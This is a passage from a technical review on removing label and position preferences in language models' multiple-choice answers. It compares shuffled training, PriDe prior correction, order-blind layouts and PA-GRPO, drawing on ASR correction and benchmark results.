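
Shuffled training lowered the word error rate on all nine collections, by half a point on average. Prior correction lowered it by almost 0.9 points on average and beat shuffling on every collection, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. After post-processing, correction still beat shuffling on eight collections and tied with it on LibriSpeech, and its average lead barely changed, from 0.37 points to 0.34.

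These changes are small compared with the ten-point gain in accuracy because the blanks cover only the words on which the candidates disagree, so errors that all five candidates share stay in the fixed text. On ATIS, post-processing lowered the corrected model's word error rate from 6.5% to 2.1%, a much larger improvement than either method of removing the preference achieved.

Prior correction alone didn't make the fill-in-the-blank format better than writing a full transcript. When SpeechGPT wrote a whole new transcript from the five candidates and the audio, it reached 2.7% on WSJ and 2.4% on ATIS, and it beat the corrected fill-in-the-blank model on five of the nine collections. ClozeGER was ahead on all nine only when it used both prior correction and post-processing.

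### Why the authors think late correction won

Hu and colleagues suggest that acquiring the preference during training was "somehow advantageous" in their framework. If the model is uncertain about a blank and picks A, it keeps the word the recogniser ranked most likely, so the transcript is no less accurate there than the recogniser's own. They argue that this safe default makes the task easier to learn, because the model can fall back on A whenever a choice is hard. Correction at inference then improves accuracy by changing some of those A answers to other options. On this account, shuffled training does worse because it removes the default while the model is still learning.

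A is safe in this sense because of how the questions are built. The authors conjecture that having a safe default helps the model learn, but they did not measure whether the model trained on ranked options learned faster or became better at judging the content of the options. Ordinary fine-tuning also does not teach a model that A is safe, because it rewards the model for giving probability to the right letter and penalizes a wrong A as much as a wrong D. The model can learn that A is often right, but the advantage of a harmless error appears only later, when someone counts the word errors. Other explanations are possible, including that the shuffled model simply needed more training.

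### How far the comparison can be trusted

The two models learned from the same questions with only the order of the options changed, which is the strength of the design. But Hu and colleagues report one result for each method on each collection, without repeated training runs or confidence intervals. They also generated answers with some random sampling, although at a setting that keeps it low.

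Some of the margins are very small when counted in words. The CORAAL test set has 100 recordings averaging 24 words, so prior correction's 0.3-point advantage there is about seven words. Its 0.2-point advantage on WSJ, which has 836 recordings, is about 28 words, and its 0.1-point advantage on LibriSpeech is about 53. A second training run could plausibly reverse any one of these results, but chance is less likely to have produced all nine. If each collection were an independent coin toss, the same method would win all nine only once in 256 attempts. This calculation doesn't rule out a cause that affects all the collections in the same way, such as training settings that suit ranked options better than shuffled ones.

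The researchers trained only SpeechGPT on shuffled options, so the experiment compares the two stages for that model alone. They repeated the rest of the experiment with Llama 2, a text-only model of similar size, and prior correction again lowered the word error rate on all nine collections, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is good evidence that correction works without the audio. SpeechGPT is built on the first version of Llama, so the two models are related.

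The paper also reports little about the shuffled model. It gives the model's word error rates but not its accuracy in filling the blanks, its estimated prior or the share of its answers that were A. Without these, a reader can't tell whether shuffling removed the preference but left a weaker model, or left some of the preference in place. (If accuracy and word errors moved together on WSJ, the shuffled model's 3.5% would correspond to an accuracy of about 89%, between the uncorrected and corrected models.) The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers shuffled each question's options once or reshuffled them on each pass through the data. The appendix gives no further details about the shuffled model.

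The researchers could have run two more tests with little extra work. They had the code and the 100 questions per collection, so they could have applied prior correction to the shuffled model. If that had closed the gap, it would have shown that the problem with shuffling was that the model still preferred one label. They could also have averaged the uncorrected model's answers over the five rotations. Order averaging doesn't apply a single estimate of the preference to every question, so it would have shown how much of the model's ability prior correction recovers.

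### What shuffling removes from a ranked list

The order of these options showed which word the recogniser preferred. Shuffling removed that information, so the model had to choose between "rarely" and "really" using only the audio and the rest of the sentence.

Earlier work on the same kind of list shows that a model can make good use of the ranking. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting an Unadaptable ASR System*, fine-tuned T5, an older and much smaller language model, to rewrite transcripts from ten candidates in ranked order. On the easier part of LibriSpeech, T5 lowered the recogniser's word error rate from 3.52% to 2.90%. When the candidates were put in random order at test time, the rate fell only to 3.31%, and when the order was reversed, it barely fell at all, to 3.50%. On three other collections, random order raised the error rate by 0.10 to 0.36 points compared with ranked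 order. In those tests T5 could only choose a candidate from the list, and the choice also took account of the recogniser's own scores, so shuffling did not remove all the ranking information.

These losses are probably larger than those shuffled training would cause. T5 was trained on ranked lists and then tested on shuffled ones, so it relied on a cue that had become misleading. A model trained on shuffled lists would learn not to rely on it. The experiment does show that fine-tuning taught T5 to use the order, although the input didn't state that the candidates were ranked. A follow-up, *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024), found that shuffling or reversing the list made no significant difference to the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were not fine-tuned on the task.

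Shuffling may also have removed a link between the answers to different blanks. In the original order, all the A options in a sentence come from one candidate, all the B options from another, and so on. In the question about "dollar" and "diplomat", B was the right answer to both blanks because the second candidate had both parts right. A model can learn that the same letter tends to be right throughout a sentence. If the researchers shuffled each blank separately, which the paper doesn't specify, the model trained on shuffled options lost this clue too.

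A fairer version of shuffled training would keep the ranking and remove only its connection with the letters, for example by writing each candidate's rank or probability next to its words. The model could then use the ranking without preferring the letter A. Hu and colleagues did not try this. The lost ranking cannot be the whole explanation for their result, because prior correction also removes A's general advantage, although the corrected model had the ranking available during training.

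Shuffling candidates makes more sense when their order has another meaning. *Game-Oriented ASR Error Correction via RAG-Enhanced LLM* (2025) describes a system that collects candidates from several speech recognisers and shuffles them in the prompt so that the language model doesn't favour one recogniser. This too has a drawback if one recogniser is more reliable than the others, but it guards against a preference that would become harmful if a recogniser changed.

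### Later comparisons

More recent research on correcting transcripts has focused instead on whether to select a candidate transcript or write a new one. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), for example, compares the two approaches for West Frisian, using lists of five candidates.

The closest later comparison of the two stages uses questions whose option order is arbitrary. In a 2026 paper on training models to ignore option order, Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe against several kinds of training, and training usually did better. With Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, PriDe raised average accuracy over all 24 option orders from 73.0% to 79.1%, while their own training method raised it to 89.3%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, which started at 94.5%, PriDe reached 95.5% and their training method reached 96.0%.

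This looks like the opposite of the speech result, but the trained models had also practised on MMLU questions with known answers, and the model that PriDe corrected had not. Much of the ten-point difference for Llama may come from that practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, without the added reward for consistent answers, reached 89.0%. A supervised method designed to reduce selection bias reached 73.3% with the same model, well below PriDe. Hu and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because both models had the same practice.

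## Removing the preference during training

Training changes the model itself, so people who use it later don't have to know it had a preference. They don't need its probabilities or a separate estimate of its prior over answer labels for each new prompt, and each question still takes one query. Training can also correct preferences that vary between questions, which a single estimated prior can't.

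These advantages matter most when a program acts on the answers and nobody checks them. This is how decision models are used, for example to route a support ticket or pick an agent's next action. They are small, fast models that read a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in one step. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten of them under several option orders. On web-browsing tasks, the steadiest model's worst-case success rate was 88.8% of its average at the first step but only 53.8% by the fifth, because the order can change the outcome at every step. Averaging over option orders reduces such errors, but averaging over eight orders cut one model's speed in the study from 41.8 questions per second to 8.5.

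The drawbacks are that the developer needs training questions with known answers and a later user can't switch the change off. How well training works also depends on exactly what it rewards.

### The loss that shuffled training minimises

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to lower a loss. For a multiple-choice question x, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the one option order in the dataset. Shuffled training uses the expected loss over all orders π, each equally likely:

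L(θ) = average over questions of E_π [ −log p_θ(ℓ_π | x, π) ]

Here ℓ_π is the correct option's label in order π. In practice, the developer draws a new order for each question on each pass through the data, so four passes cover at most 4 of the 24 possible orders of a four-option question.

Shuffling makes every label equally likely to be correct for any question. Suppose A is the correct label for 40% of the original questions, and B, C and D for 20% each. A model that doesn't use the content can assign each label a probability equal to its frequency, for an average loss of 1.33. This is lower than the 1.39 it would get from equal probabilities, so training favours a preference for A. After shuffling, the same unequal probabilities give a loss of 1.44, and equal probabilities give the lowest loss possible without using the content. If a model does use the content, and its score for an option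 is a content score plus a fixed bonus for the label, the shuffled loss is also lowest when all the bonuses are equal.

However, this loss doesn't compare a model's answers to the same question under different orders. On a question with two options, one model might give the correct option a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, while another gives it 0.6 both times. Both have an average loss of 0.51, although only the first model changes its answer when the order changes.

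Training puts some indirect pressure on the model to be consistent. If the first model gave the correct option its average probability, 0.65, in both orders, its loss would fall to 0.43. With unlimited data and training, the model with the lowest loss would ignore the order completely, but real fine-tuning stops well short of that.

### Training data can set the direction

The clearest test of whether training data create a position preference comes from search, where position means the relevant passage's place in a document. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Many retrievers do better when the relevant passage is near the beginning. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, had a language model write queries, each answerable from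 only the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article. They fine-tuned each of eight pretrained models separately on beginning queries, middle queries, end queries and an even mix of the three. Every training set had about 40,900 examples and the same range of document lengths.

All eight models came to favour the position that their training set emphasised. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, scored 0.67 on early evidence after training on beginnings and 0.42 after training on ends. On late evidence, it scored 0.41 and 0.70 respectively. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right document is nearer the top of the results. Before this training, some models had leaned slightly towards the start of a document and others towards the end, so training sometimes reversed an existing tendency.

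The even mix made the models much less sensitive to position. On the one benchmark used to test all eight models, it shrank the relative gap between the best and worst positions by 57% to 87%, compared with the worst of the three one-sided training sets. Average scores were about equal to or higher than those from the best one-sided set. Some preference remained, with scores at the worst position still 7% to 14% below those at the best.

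Balanced training lowers performance when the real task is unbalanced. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark whose evidence mostly comes early, training on beginnings gave an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for the even mix. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the even mix scored 0.39 and training on beginnings scored 0.35.

A retriever has no answer labels, so these results apply to multiple-choice questions only by analogy. A little direct evidence comes from Wang (2024), who found in *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions* that balancing the fine-tuning data improved accuracy on test questions.

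A fine-tuned model can also prefer a label that was not overrepresented in its training data. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nearly 100,000 MMLU training questions in which A was the least common correct label, at 22.2%. Yet the model's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 65.7% when they moved every correct answer to A. The label counts alone would have suggested a slight preference against A.

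### Shuffling when the labels are already balanced

*Maya a1* tests what shuffling adds when the correct answer already appears equally often in every position. It uses Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters. Laya puts a marker before each option, reads the whole input at once, scores each marker and picks the option with the highest score. Because it never writes a letter, any preference for a slot in the list is for the position, not the letter.

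A larger language model wrote 2,818 training examples, such as customer messages with the question "Which department should handle this?" and the options billing, technical and other. The correct answers were spread evenly over the options. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Laya on these examples, each for four passes. They kept the options in their listed order for one version and shuffled them anew on every pass for the other. They then tested both versions on 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options.

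| Version | Flip rate | Average accuracy | Accuracy after voting over orders | Preference with 12 identical options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Laya | 25.8% | 69.1% | 69.7% | 4.9 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned, listed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 86.2% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned, order-blind layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 1.2 to 1 |

Fine-tuning on the examples with their answer options in the listed order lowered the flip rate by 14.4 points, and shuffling the options lowered it by another 4.2. Shuffling didn't improve accuracy.

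Even the 4.2-point difference depends on which training runs you compare. Across different random seeds, four shuffled runs had flip rates between 7.2% and 9.6%, and three unshuffled runs had rates between 8.6% and 13.8%. The averages are 8.5% and 11.3%, a difference of 2.8 points. The best unshuffled run had a lower flip rate than two of the shuffled runs. Shuffling probably helps, but seven runs with overlapping results are too few to establish by how much.

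One likely reason shuffling helps even when the labels are balanced is that "billing" always came first in the listed order. A model could learn to choose the first slot for messages about invoices without reading what that slot contains. This shortcut still works when every slot is correct equally often, but it fails once shuffling moves "billing" between slots. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

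The last column of the table comes from a test in which every option had the same description, so content couldn't favour any of them. With 12 options, the original model gave the most probable slot 4.9 times the probability of the least probable one. Shuffled training reduced this ratio to 2.2, but training in the listed order reduced it to 1.4. With three options, the shuffled model again had a stronger preference than the model trained in the listed order, and with five the two were equal. These results don't fit well with the idea that shuffling works by removing a general preference for certain positions, although they come from one run of each version.

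The leftover preference had little effect on real questions. The researchers asked each model to choose a support ticket's topic from 12 options, which they arranged in 24 random orders. Accuracy varied with the correct option's position by 4.5 points for the model trained without shuffling and by 1.4 points for the model trained with it. Chance could easily produce the 1.4-point variation.

Here too, the flips were concentrated in low-confidence answers. The original model flipped on 54% of the third of questions where it was least confident, 16% of the middle third and 8% of the highest third. After shuffled training, the model's confidence exceeded the original cut-off for the highest third on 761 of the 951 questions, and it flipped on only 0.7% of those. The shuffled model was right 43.7% of the time on the 68 questions where it flipped and 89.6% on the rest. A user could therefore send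 the low-confidence answers to a person.

Voting over several option orders raised the original model's accuracy by only 0.6 points and took 4.1 times the computation. Most of that model's errors were the same in every order, so voting couldn't correct them. Voting didn't improve the accuracy of the model trained on shuffled options.

The same language model wrote the training and test questions, which gives both fine-tuned versions an advantage over the original model. Some of the 17-point gain in accuracy may come from learning the style of those questions. The comparison between shuffled and unshuffled training doesn't have this problem.

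### Shuffling and PriDe on the same model

Liu and colleagues compared removing the preference during training with correcting it at inference, using a decision model they fine-tuned from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. The correct options in the 891,107 training examples were spread evenly over all positions. They tested the model on seven datasets, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and several in which the model sorts a customer's request into one of dozens of categories.

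Their main measure is the accuracy drop, which is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, so 0 is best. They ask each question with K options in K different orders, so that each option appears in every position once. A question counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the model answers it correctly in all K orders.

| Version | Passes through the training data | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets |
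|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 59.5% |
| Baseline with PriDe | 1 | 67.9% | 12.5 | 59.6% |
| New random order on each pass | 2 | 68.6% | 9.8 | 58.7% |
| New random order on each pass | 4 | 67.7% | 9.5 | 57.1% |
| Same order on each pass | 4 | 67.1% | 14.2 | 56.9% |
| Baseline, averaged over 8 orders | 1 | 68.7% | 3.5 | 60.5% |
| Order-blind layout | 1 | 67.9% | 0.0 | 59.0% |

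Among the models that had four passes, shuffling lowered the drop by 4.7 points, from the 14.2 points seen when the order stayed the same. Compared with the baseline, which had fewer passes, four shuffled passes cut the drop by less than one point. This gain was small because extra passes in the same order raised the drop, probably because the model began to memorise the examples. The extra passes also lowered accuracy on the three datasets unlike the training data. Shuffling is therefore worthwhile for a developer who already plans several passes, but it isn't worth adding passes just to show the model more orders.

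The correct answers in the baseline's training data were already spread over the positions, so its single pass had much the same effect as one pass of shuffled training, and the model had no strong preference to remove. Training on nearly 900,000 balanced examples still left a drop of 10.4 points.

This also explains why PriDe had so little to remove. On MMLU it changed the drop from 9.1 to 9.3 points, and on ARC-Challenge from 4.9 to 5.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the remaining sensitivity is mainly specific to each question. PriDe made the drop substantially larger only on the datasets with many options. On CLINC150, the drop rose from 10.7 to 16.9 points. That dataset has 151 options and 200 test questions, so a 5% sample contains ten questions, far too few to estimate 151 preferences reliably. A larger sample might have prevented the increase.

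Shuffling also worked poorly on long lists of options. With four passes, it lowered the drop on MMLU from 9.1 to 7.6 points but raised it from 11.0 to 15.1 points on MASSIVE, which has 60 options. Four random orders cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orders of 60 options.

### Layouts that hide the order

A developer can also build the model so that it cannot detect the order of the options. Normally, a model reads the options as one long text, where every word has a position number and the model can use the other options when it processes each one. In an order-blind layout, every option starts at the same position number, and the model processes each option using the question but not the other options. It processes the options together only in the final scoring step.

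In the Maya experiment, Laya changed its answer on 0.5% of questions after fine-tuning with such a layout, and its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the ordinary shuffled version. Liu and colleagues' version, tree attention, eliminated the accuracy drop, matched the baseline's average accuracy and needed only one query, although each training step took about 1.2 times as long. The method can also work when added only at inference. When they switched it on for the baseline, which had trained with the normal layout, average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

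Making a model order-blind requires access to the inside of the model, so a customer who can only send text to a commercial service can't do it. It also hides only the positions of the options, and the model can still prefer certain labels. When the options in the Maya test had identical descriptions and randomly assigned letters, the order-blind model still preferred some letters over others. Like shuffled training, this method also prevents the model from using the order of the options as evidence when that order is informative.

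### Training the model to give the same answer

Unlike shuffling, point-wise intelligent feedback (PIF) adds a penalty to the training objective. The 2024 paper on symbol binding, which used this method, attributes selection bias to a weak link between each label and its content. PIF therefore trains the model to write both, such as "A: heat" for the radiator question, and shows it one wrong pairing per question, such as "C: light". The loss penalises the model if it gives the wrong pairing a probability above a small threshold.

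With the smaller Llama 2 on MMLU, moving all the correct answers to one letter changed accuracy by 7.7 points on average after ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.7 points after PIF. But adding a shuffled copy of each training question also reduced the change to 2.7 points, and PIF was only slightly more accurate (55.0% compared with 54.3%).

PA-GRPO rewards consistency directly. Zheng and colleagues, a different group from the one that introduced PriDe, presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026. The method modifies GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one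 less likely.

Ordinary GRPO treats each option order as a separate prompt, which can hide a label preference. Suppose a model always answers A. Within any one order, all its answers earn the same reward, high if A is correct and low otherwise. No answer differs from the average, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing.

PA-GRPO puts five orders of the same question's options into one permutation group: the four rotations and the reverse of the original order. The model generates eight answers for each order, and PA-GRPO compares all 40 with one another. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with small adjustments for length and format. Each answer also gets a consistency reward, which is 1 if it chose the option content most common among the 40 answers and −1 otherwise. If two contents tie for most common, every answer gets a consistency reward of −1.

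The next table shows the example of the model that always answers A, for a question with options W, X, Y and Z, where W is correct. It omits the small adjustments.

| Order | Content chosen | Advantage in ordinary GRPO | Advantage across the group, correctness only | Advantage across the group, with consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | W (correct) | 0 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| X, Y, Z, W | X | 0 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
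| Y, Z, W, X | Y | 0 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Z, W, X, Y | Z | 0 | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Z, Y, X, W | Z | 0 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

Comparing answers across the group of option orders solves the problem, because training then makes A more likely in the order where A is correct and less likely in the others. A model that answers based on the content of the options would show the same pattern.

The consistency reward is less clearly helpful here. Z comes first in two of the five orders, so it becomes the most common choice. Its consistency reward cancels the penalty for being wrong, so training strengthens Z as much as the correct answer. This happens whenever the most common choice is wrong, because a correct answer then earns 1 − 1 = 0 and the common wrong answer earns −1 + 1 = 0. If the consistency reward counted double, the common wrong answer would earn more than the correct one.

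The results fit this arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% on ARC-Challenge with ordinary GRPO, 87.8% when Zheng and colleagues added only the consistency reward, and 89.7% when they added only the group-wide advantage. Doubling the weight of the consistency reward in the full method lowered accuracy on all three exam benchmarks, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. But the full method usually gave more consistent answers than either part alone. Because the consistency reward doesn't depend on the answer key, a developer could in principle apply it to questions without known answers.

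### PA-GRPO, ordinary GRPO and PriDe compared

Zheng and colleagues tested the models on all 24 orders of each question's answer options. They used ARC-Challenge, TinyMMLU (a small sample of MMLU), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Each cell in the next table shows average accuracy, then consistency, which is the average share of the 24 orders in which the model chose its most common answer to a question.

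| Model and method | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 73.0% / 82.5% | 54.2% / 68.9% | 27.3% / 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PriDe | 79.1% / 83.0% | 59.7% / 69.5% | 31.0% / 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary GRPO | 89.0% / 92.1% | 67.3% / 77.9% | 29.5% / 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PA-GRPO | 89.3% / 92.9% | 67.9% / 81.9% | 32.1% / 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 94.5% / 97.2% | 76.5% / 86.0% | 40.4% / 59.9% |
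| Qwen3-32B, PriDe | 95.5% / 97.4% | 79.9% / 84.1% | 49.7% / 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary GRPO | 95.3% / 98.1% | 85.2% / 91.4% | 53.2% / 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, PA-GRPO | 96.0% / 98.3% | 86.8% / 91.8% | 54.1% / 75.1% |

PA-GRPO beats PriDe in every cell. However, for Llama the comparison mixes two ways of answering. The figures for the untrained model are identical to those that the paper gives elsewhere for direct answers, in which the model doesn't reason first. The PA-GRPO figures are identical to those for answers after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helps the untrained model too, so the table credits training with gains that reasoning alone would have brought. The paper's separate figures for Llama allow a fairer comparison:

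| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct | 73.0% / 82.5% | 54.2% / 68.9% | 27.3% / 40.0% |
| PA-GRPO, direct | 86.5% / 89.9% | 66.5% / 77.9% | 31.0% / 54.1% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 84.6% / 84.2% | 62.4% / 74.3% | 24.5% / 53.9% |
| PA-GRPO, with reasoning | 89.3% / 92.9% | 67.9% / 81.9% | 32.1% / 57.2% |

For direct answers, PA-GRPO still raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 13.5 points, compared with 16.3 in the mixed comparison. When the model reasoned both before and after training, accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. Consistency on ARC-Challenge rose by 7.4 points for direct answers and by 8.7 with reasoning, so the improvement in consistency doesn't depend on the mixed comparison.

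When PriDe also uses direct answers, PA-GRPO's accuracy lead over it shrinks from 10.2 to 7.4 points on ARC-Challenge and from 8.2 to 6.8 on TinyMMLU, and disappears on GPQA, where both score 31.0%. PA-GRPO is still more consistent on all three benchmarks, by 5.0 to 8.4 points.

The researchers explain in the appendix how they estimated PriDe's prior, but not whether the model reasoned before answering, and neither possibility fits the results well. If it answered directly, PriDe's 79.1% accuracy on ARC-Challenge is slightly better than the 78.9% from a majority vote of the untrained model over all 24 orders. That would be surprising, because averaging over orders improved accuracy several times as much as PriDe did in the original PriDe experiments. If the model reasoned first, PriDe lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points. The PriDe figures are therefore weak evidence for whether to remove the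 preference during training or at inference.

The trained models also had an advantage because they had practiced on MMLU questions. The researchers had kept only the questions that Llama answered inconsistently when the order of the options changed. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the options reordered and one without, and apply PriDe to the second.

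Ordinary GRPO is a better comparison for PA-GRPO because it had the same training budget and the same rewards for correctness, length and format. It was also trained on the reordered prompts, as independent examples, which makes it a form of shuffled training by reinforcement learning. For Llama, PA-GRPO improved on it by 0.3 to 2.6 points in accuracy and 0.8 to 4.0 points in consistency. For Qwen3-32B, the gains in consistency were all below one point. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from practice on reordered questions rather than from the group-wide advantage or the consistency reward. The experiment had no GRPO run that kept the original order, so it can't separate the effect of reordering from that of practice. The Maya experiment did have such a control, and there practice accounted for more than three quarters of the reduction in flips.

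The permutation-aware parts helped more when Llama had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations used for this purpose, the untrained model chose the same reply in both orders only 25.2% of the time when it answered directly, so it usually repeated the same letter. Reasoning before answering raised this consistency to 68.2%. Consistency was 80.6% with ordinary GRPO, 88.0% with PA-GRPO and 46.2% with PriDe.

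A model that has learned to ignore one kind of reordering may still be sensitive to others. In training, the letters stayed in alphabetical order and only the contents of the options moved. Zheng and colleagues also tested the trained Llama after reordering only the letters, so that the first option might be labeled C, and after moving the options together with their letters. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was 89.3% with the reordering used in training and about 81% with either of the others. On PreferenceBench, a benchmark of paired replies, its consistency fell from 87.2% to 62.8% when only the letters changed. The paper gives no such figures for the untrained model, so training may still have helped in these formats. But someone who labels the options in an unusual way can't assume that the preference is gone.

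## Using more than one stage

The best argument for combining stages is that a model can go wrong on a multiple-choice test in at least three ways, and no single method fixes them all. The model may favour one letter on every question, which prior correction targets. It may change its answer when the options move, without favouring any letter overall. Order averaging makes its answers more consistent, and so can PA-GRPO, the training method of Zheng and colleagues, or an order-blind layout. The model may also give the same wrong answer in every order. If it doesn't know the answer, it needs training on the subject.

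Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, measured how much of the problem a single correction can address. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reading-comprehension questions from RACE++, a collection of English exams for Chinese students, with the four options in all 24 orders. Their sensitivity score is the average distance between the model's probabilities in two different orders. It is 0 if the probabilities never change and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

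| Correction | Accuracy | Sensitivity to order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 0.67 |
| One correction for all questions | 61.9% | 0.58 |
| A separate correction for each question | 66.7% | 0.35 |
| Averaging over all 24 orders | 68.3% | 0 |

Applying the same correction to every question hardly helped, because most of the preference varied from question to question. Correcting each question separately worked much better, but it needed all 24 orders of the answer options. A sensitivity of 0.35 still remained, so even within one question, part of the effect of order was not a fixed preference for a letter.

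### The flip rate multiplied by the skew

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues showed that a common measure of selection bias is exactly the product of two quantities. The measure is the standard deviation, across letters, of the share of answers the model gives to each letter. If every option appears equally often under every letter, an unbiased model answering four-option questions gives each letter a quarter of its answers, and the standard deviation is zero.

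The proof takes a few lines. A model answers questions with K options under all K rotations. If a question doesn't flip, the model keeps choosing the same content, which appears under each letter once, so the question adds one answer to every letter. Only the flipping questions can make the totals uneven. Let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. The share of all answers on that letter is

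f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K)

Each letter's deviation from an even share is therefore F times its deviation among the flipping questions alone, and the standard deviations are in the same proportion:

SD(f) = F × SD(g)

SD(g) is the positional skew. Here are two invented models with the same product:

| | Flip rate | Flipping questions' answers at A | At each of B, C and D | Positional skew | All answers at A | At each of B, C and D | Product |
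|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40% | 40% | 20% | 8.7 points | 31% | 23% | 3.5 points |
| Model Q | 10% | 85% | 5% | 34.6 points | 31% | 23% | 3.5 points |

These models need different treatment, but an evaluator who sees only the final column, or only the overall shares, can't tell them apart. Model Q rarely changes its answer, but when it does, it nearly always picks A, so dividing out a preference for A should help. Model P is unstable on two questions in five and has only a mild label preference, so the same correction wouldn't remove most of its instability.

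Real models can differ in this way too. Qwen2.5-72B on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logic, have nearly the same product of flip rate and skew, but one has the higher flip rate and the other has the greater skew. If the correct option appears under each letter equally often, RStd is also a product of two factors, the flip rate and how much accuracy on the flipping questions varies with the correct letter.

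The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model changes its answer when the options are reordered or why it favors one label. It also holds only when the orders are balanced. With four orders drawn at random, the product typically differed from the true standard deviation by about a sixth.

### Prior correction and reversed orders on 41 models

Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew for 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. The flip rate is strongly related to accuracy, falling as accuracy rises (rank correlation −0.95), while the skew is only loosely related to accuracy (−0.33).

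Flips are more common when the gap between a question's two leading letters is small, and this pattern is strongest in the most accurate third of the tests. When a question that flips is compared with one that doesn't, the one that flips has the smaller gap 91% of the time in that third and 85% of the time overall. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the pattern also appears among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation. Within that group, questions whose wrong answer moved had a smaller gap 76% of the time when compared with questions whose wrong answer stayed. The experiment doesn't establish that uncertainty causes the flips.

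The skew follows the label preference that PriDe estimates. On four-option tests, answers to the flipping questions leaned towards the letters with the highest estimated preference. The median cosine similarity between the two patterns was 0.87, where 1 means they match exactly. When the researchers assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters, the similarity was −0.10.

They then compared prior correction with the reversal product, a low-compute form of order averaging. The evaluator asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. The next table covers the tests with at least three options. The accuracy gap is the accuracy when the correct option is at the best letter minus the accuracy when it is at the worst.

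| Method | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Change in skew | Accuracy gap between letters | Change in accuracy | Change in stable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Batch calibration | 2.6% | 1.3% | −39% | 8.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 15.9% | 0.9% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
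| PriDe, then reversal product | 16.7% | 1.0% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | 16.9% | 0.9% | −46% | 4.6 | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe lowered the skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped. The reversal product removed far more flips. The two methods look about equally good by the accuracy gap alone, but only the reversal product made comparisons between models more consistent. Without correction, moving from one rotation to another changed which of two models was ahead in 15.4% of comparisons. PriDe left that figure unchanged, and the reversal product lowered it to 10.6%.

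Combining the reversal product with a prior correction narrowed the accuracy gap most, to 5.3 points with PriDe and 4.6 with a version of batch calibration. But the combination barely raised accuracy above that of the reversal product alone, and it didn't make the ranking of models any steadier. Applying two prior corrections in a row also added little.

Combining reversal with PriDe works because reversing the options cancels only part of a label preference. Reversal moves an option at A to D and an option at B to C, so multiplying the probabilities from the two orders adds the preferences for each pair of letters. If a model adds 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the log scores of A, B, C and D, every option receives a total of zero and the preference disappears. If it adds 1, −1, −1 and 1 instead, options at the ends receive 2 and options in the middle receive −2, so the preference remains. On four-option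 tests, about half of a typical preference remained. PriDe can remove both kinds of preference if they are constant, and it adds few queries. With a 5% sample and four options, the combination takes about 2.1 queries per question.

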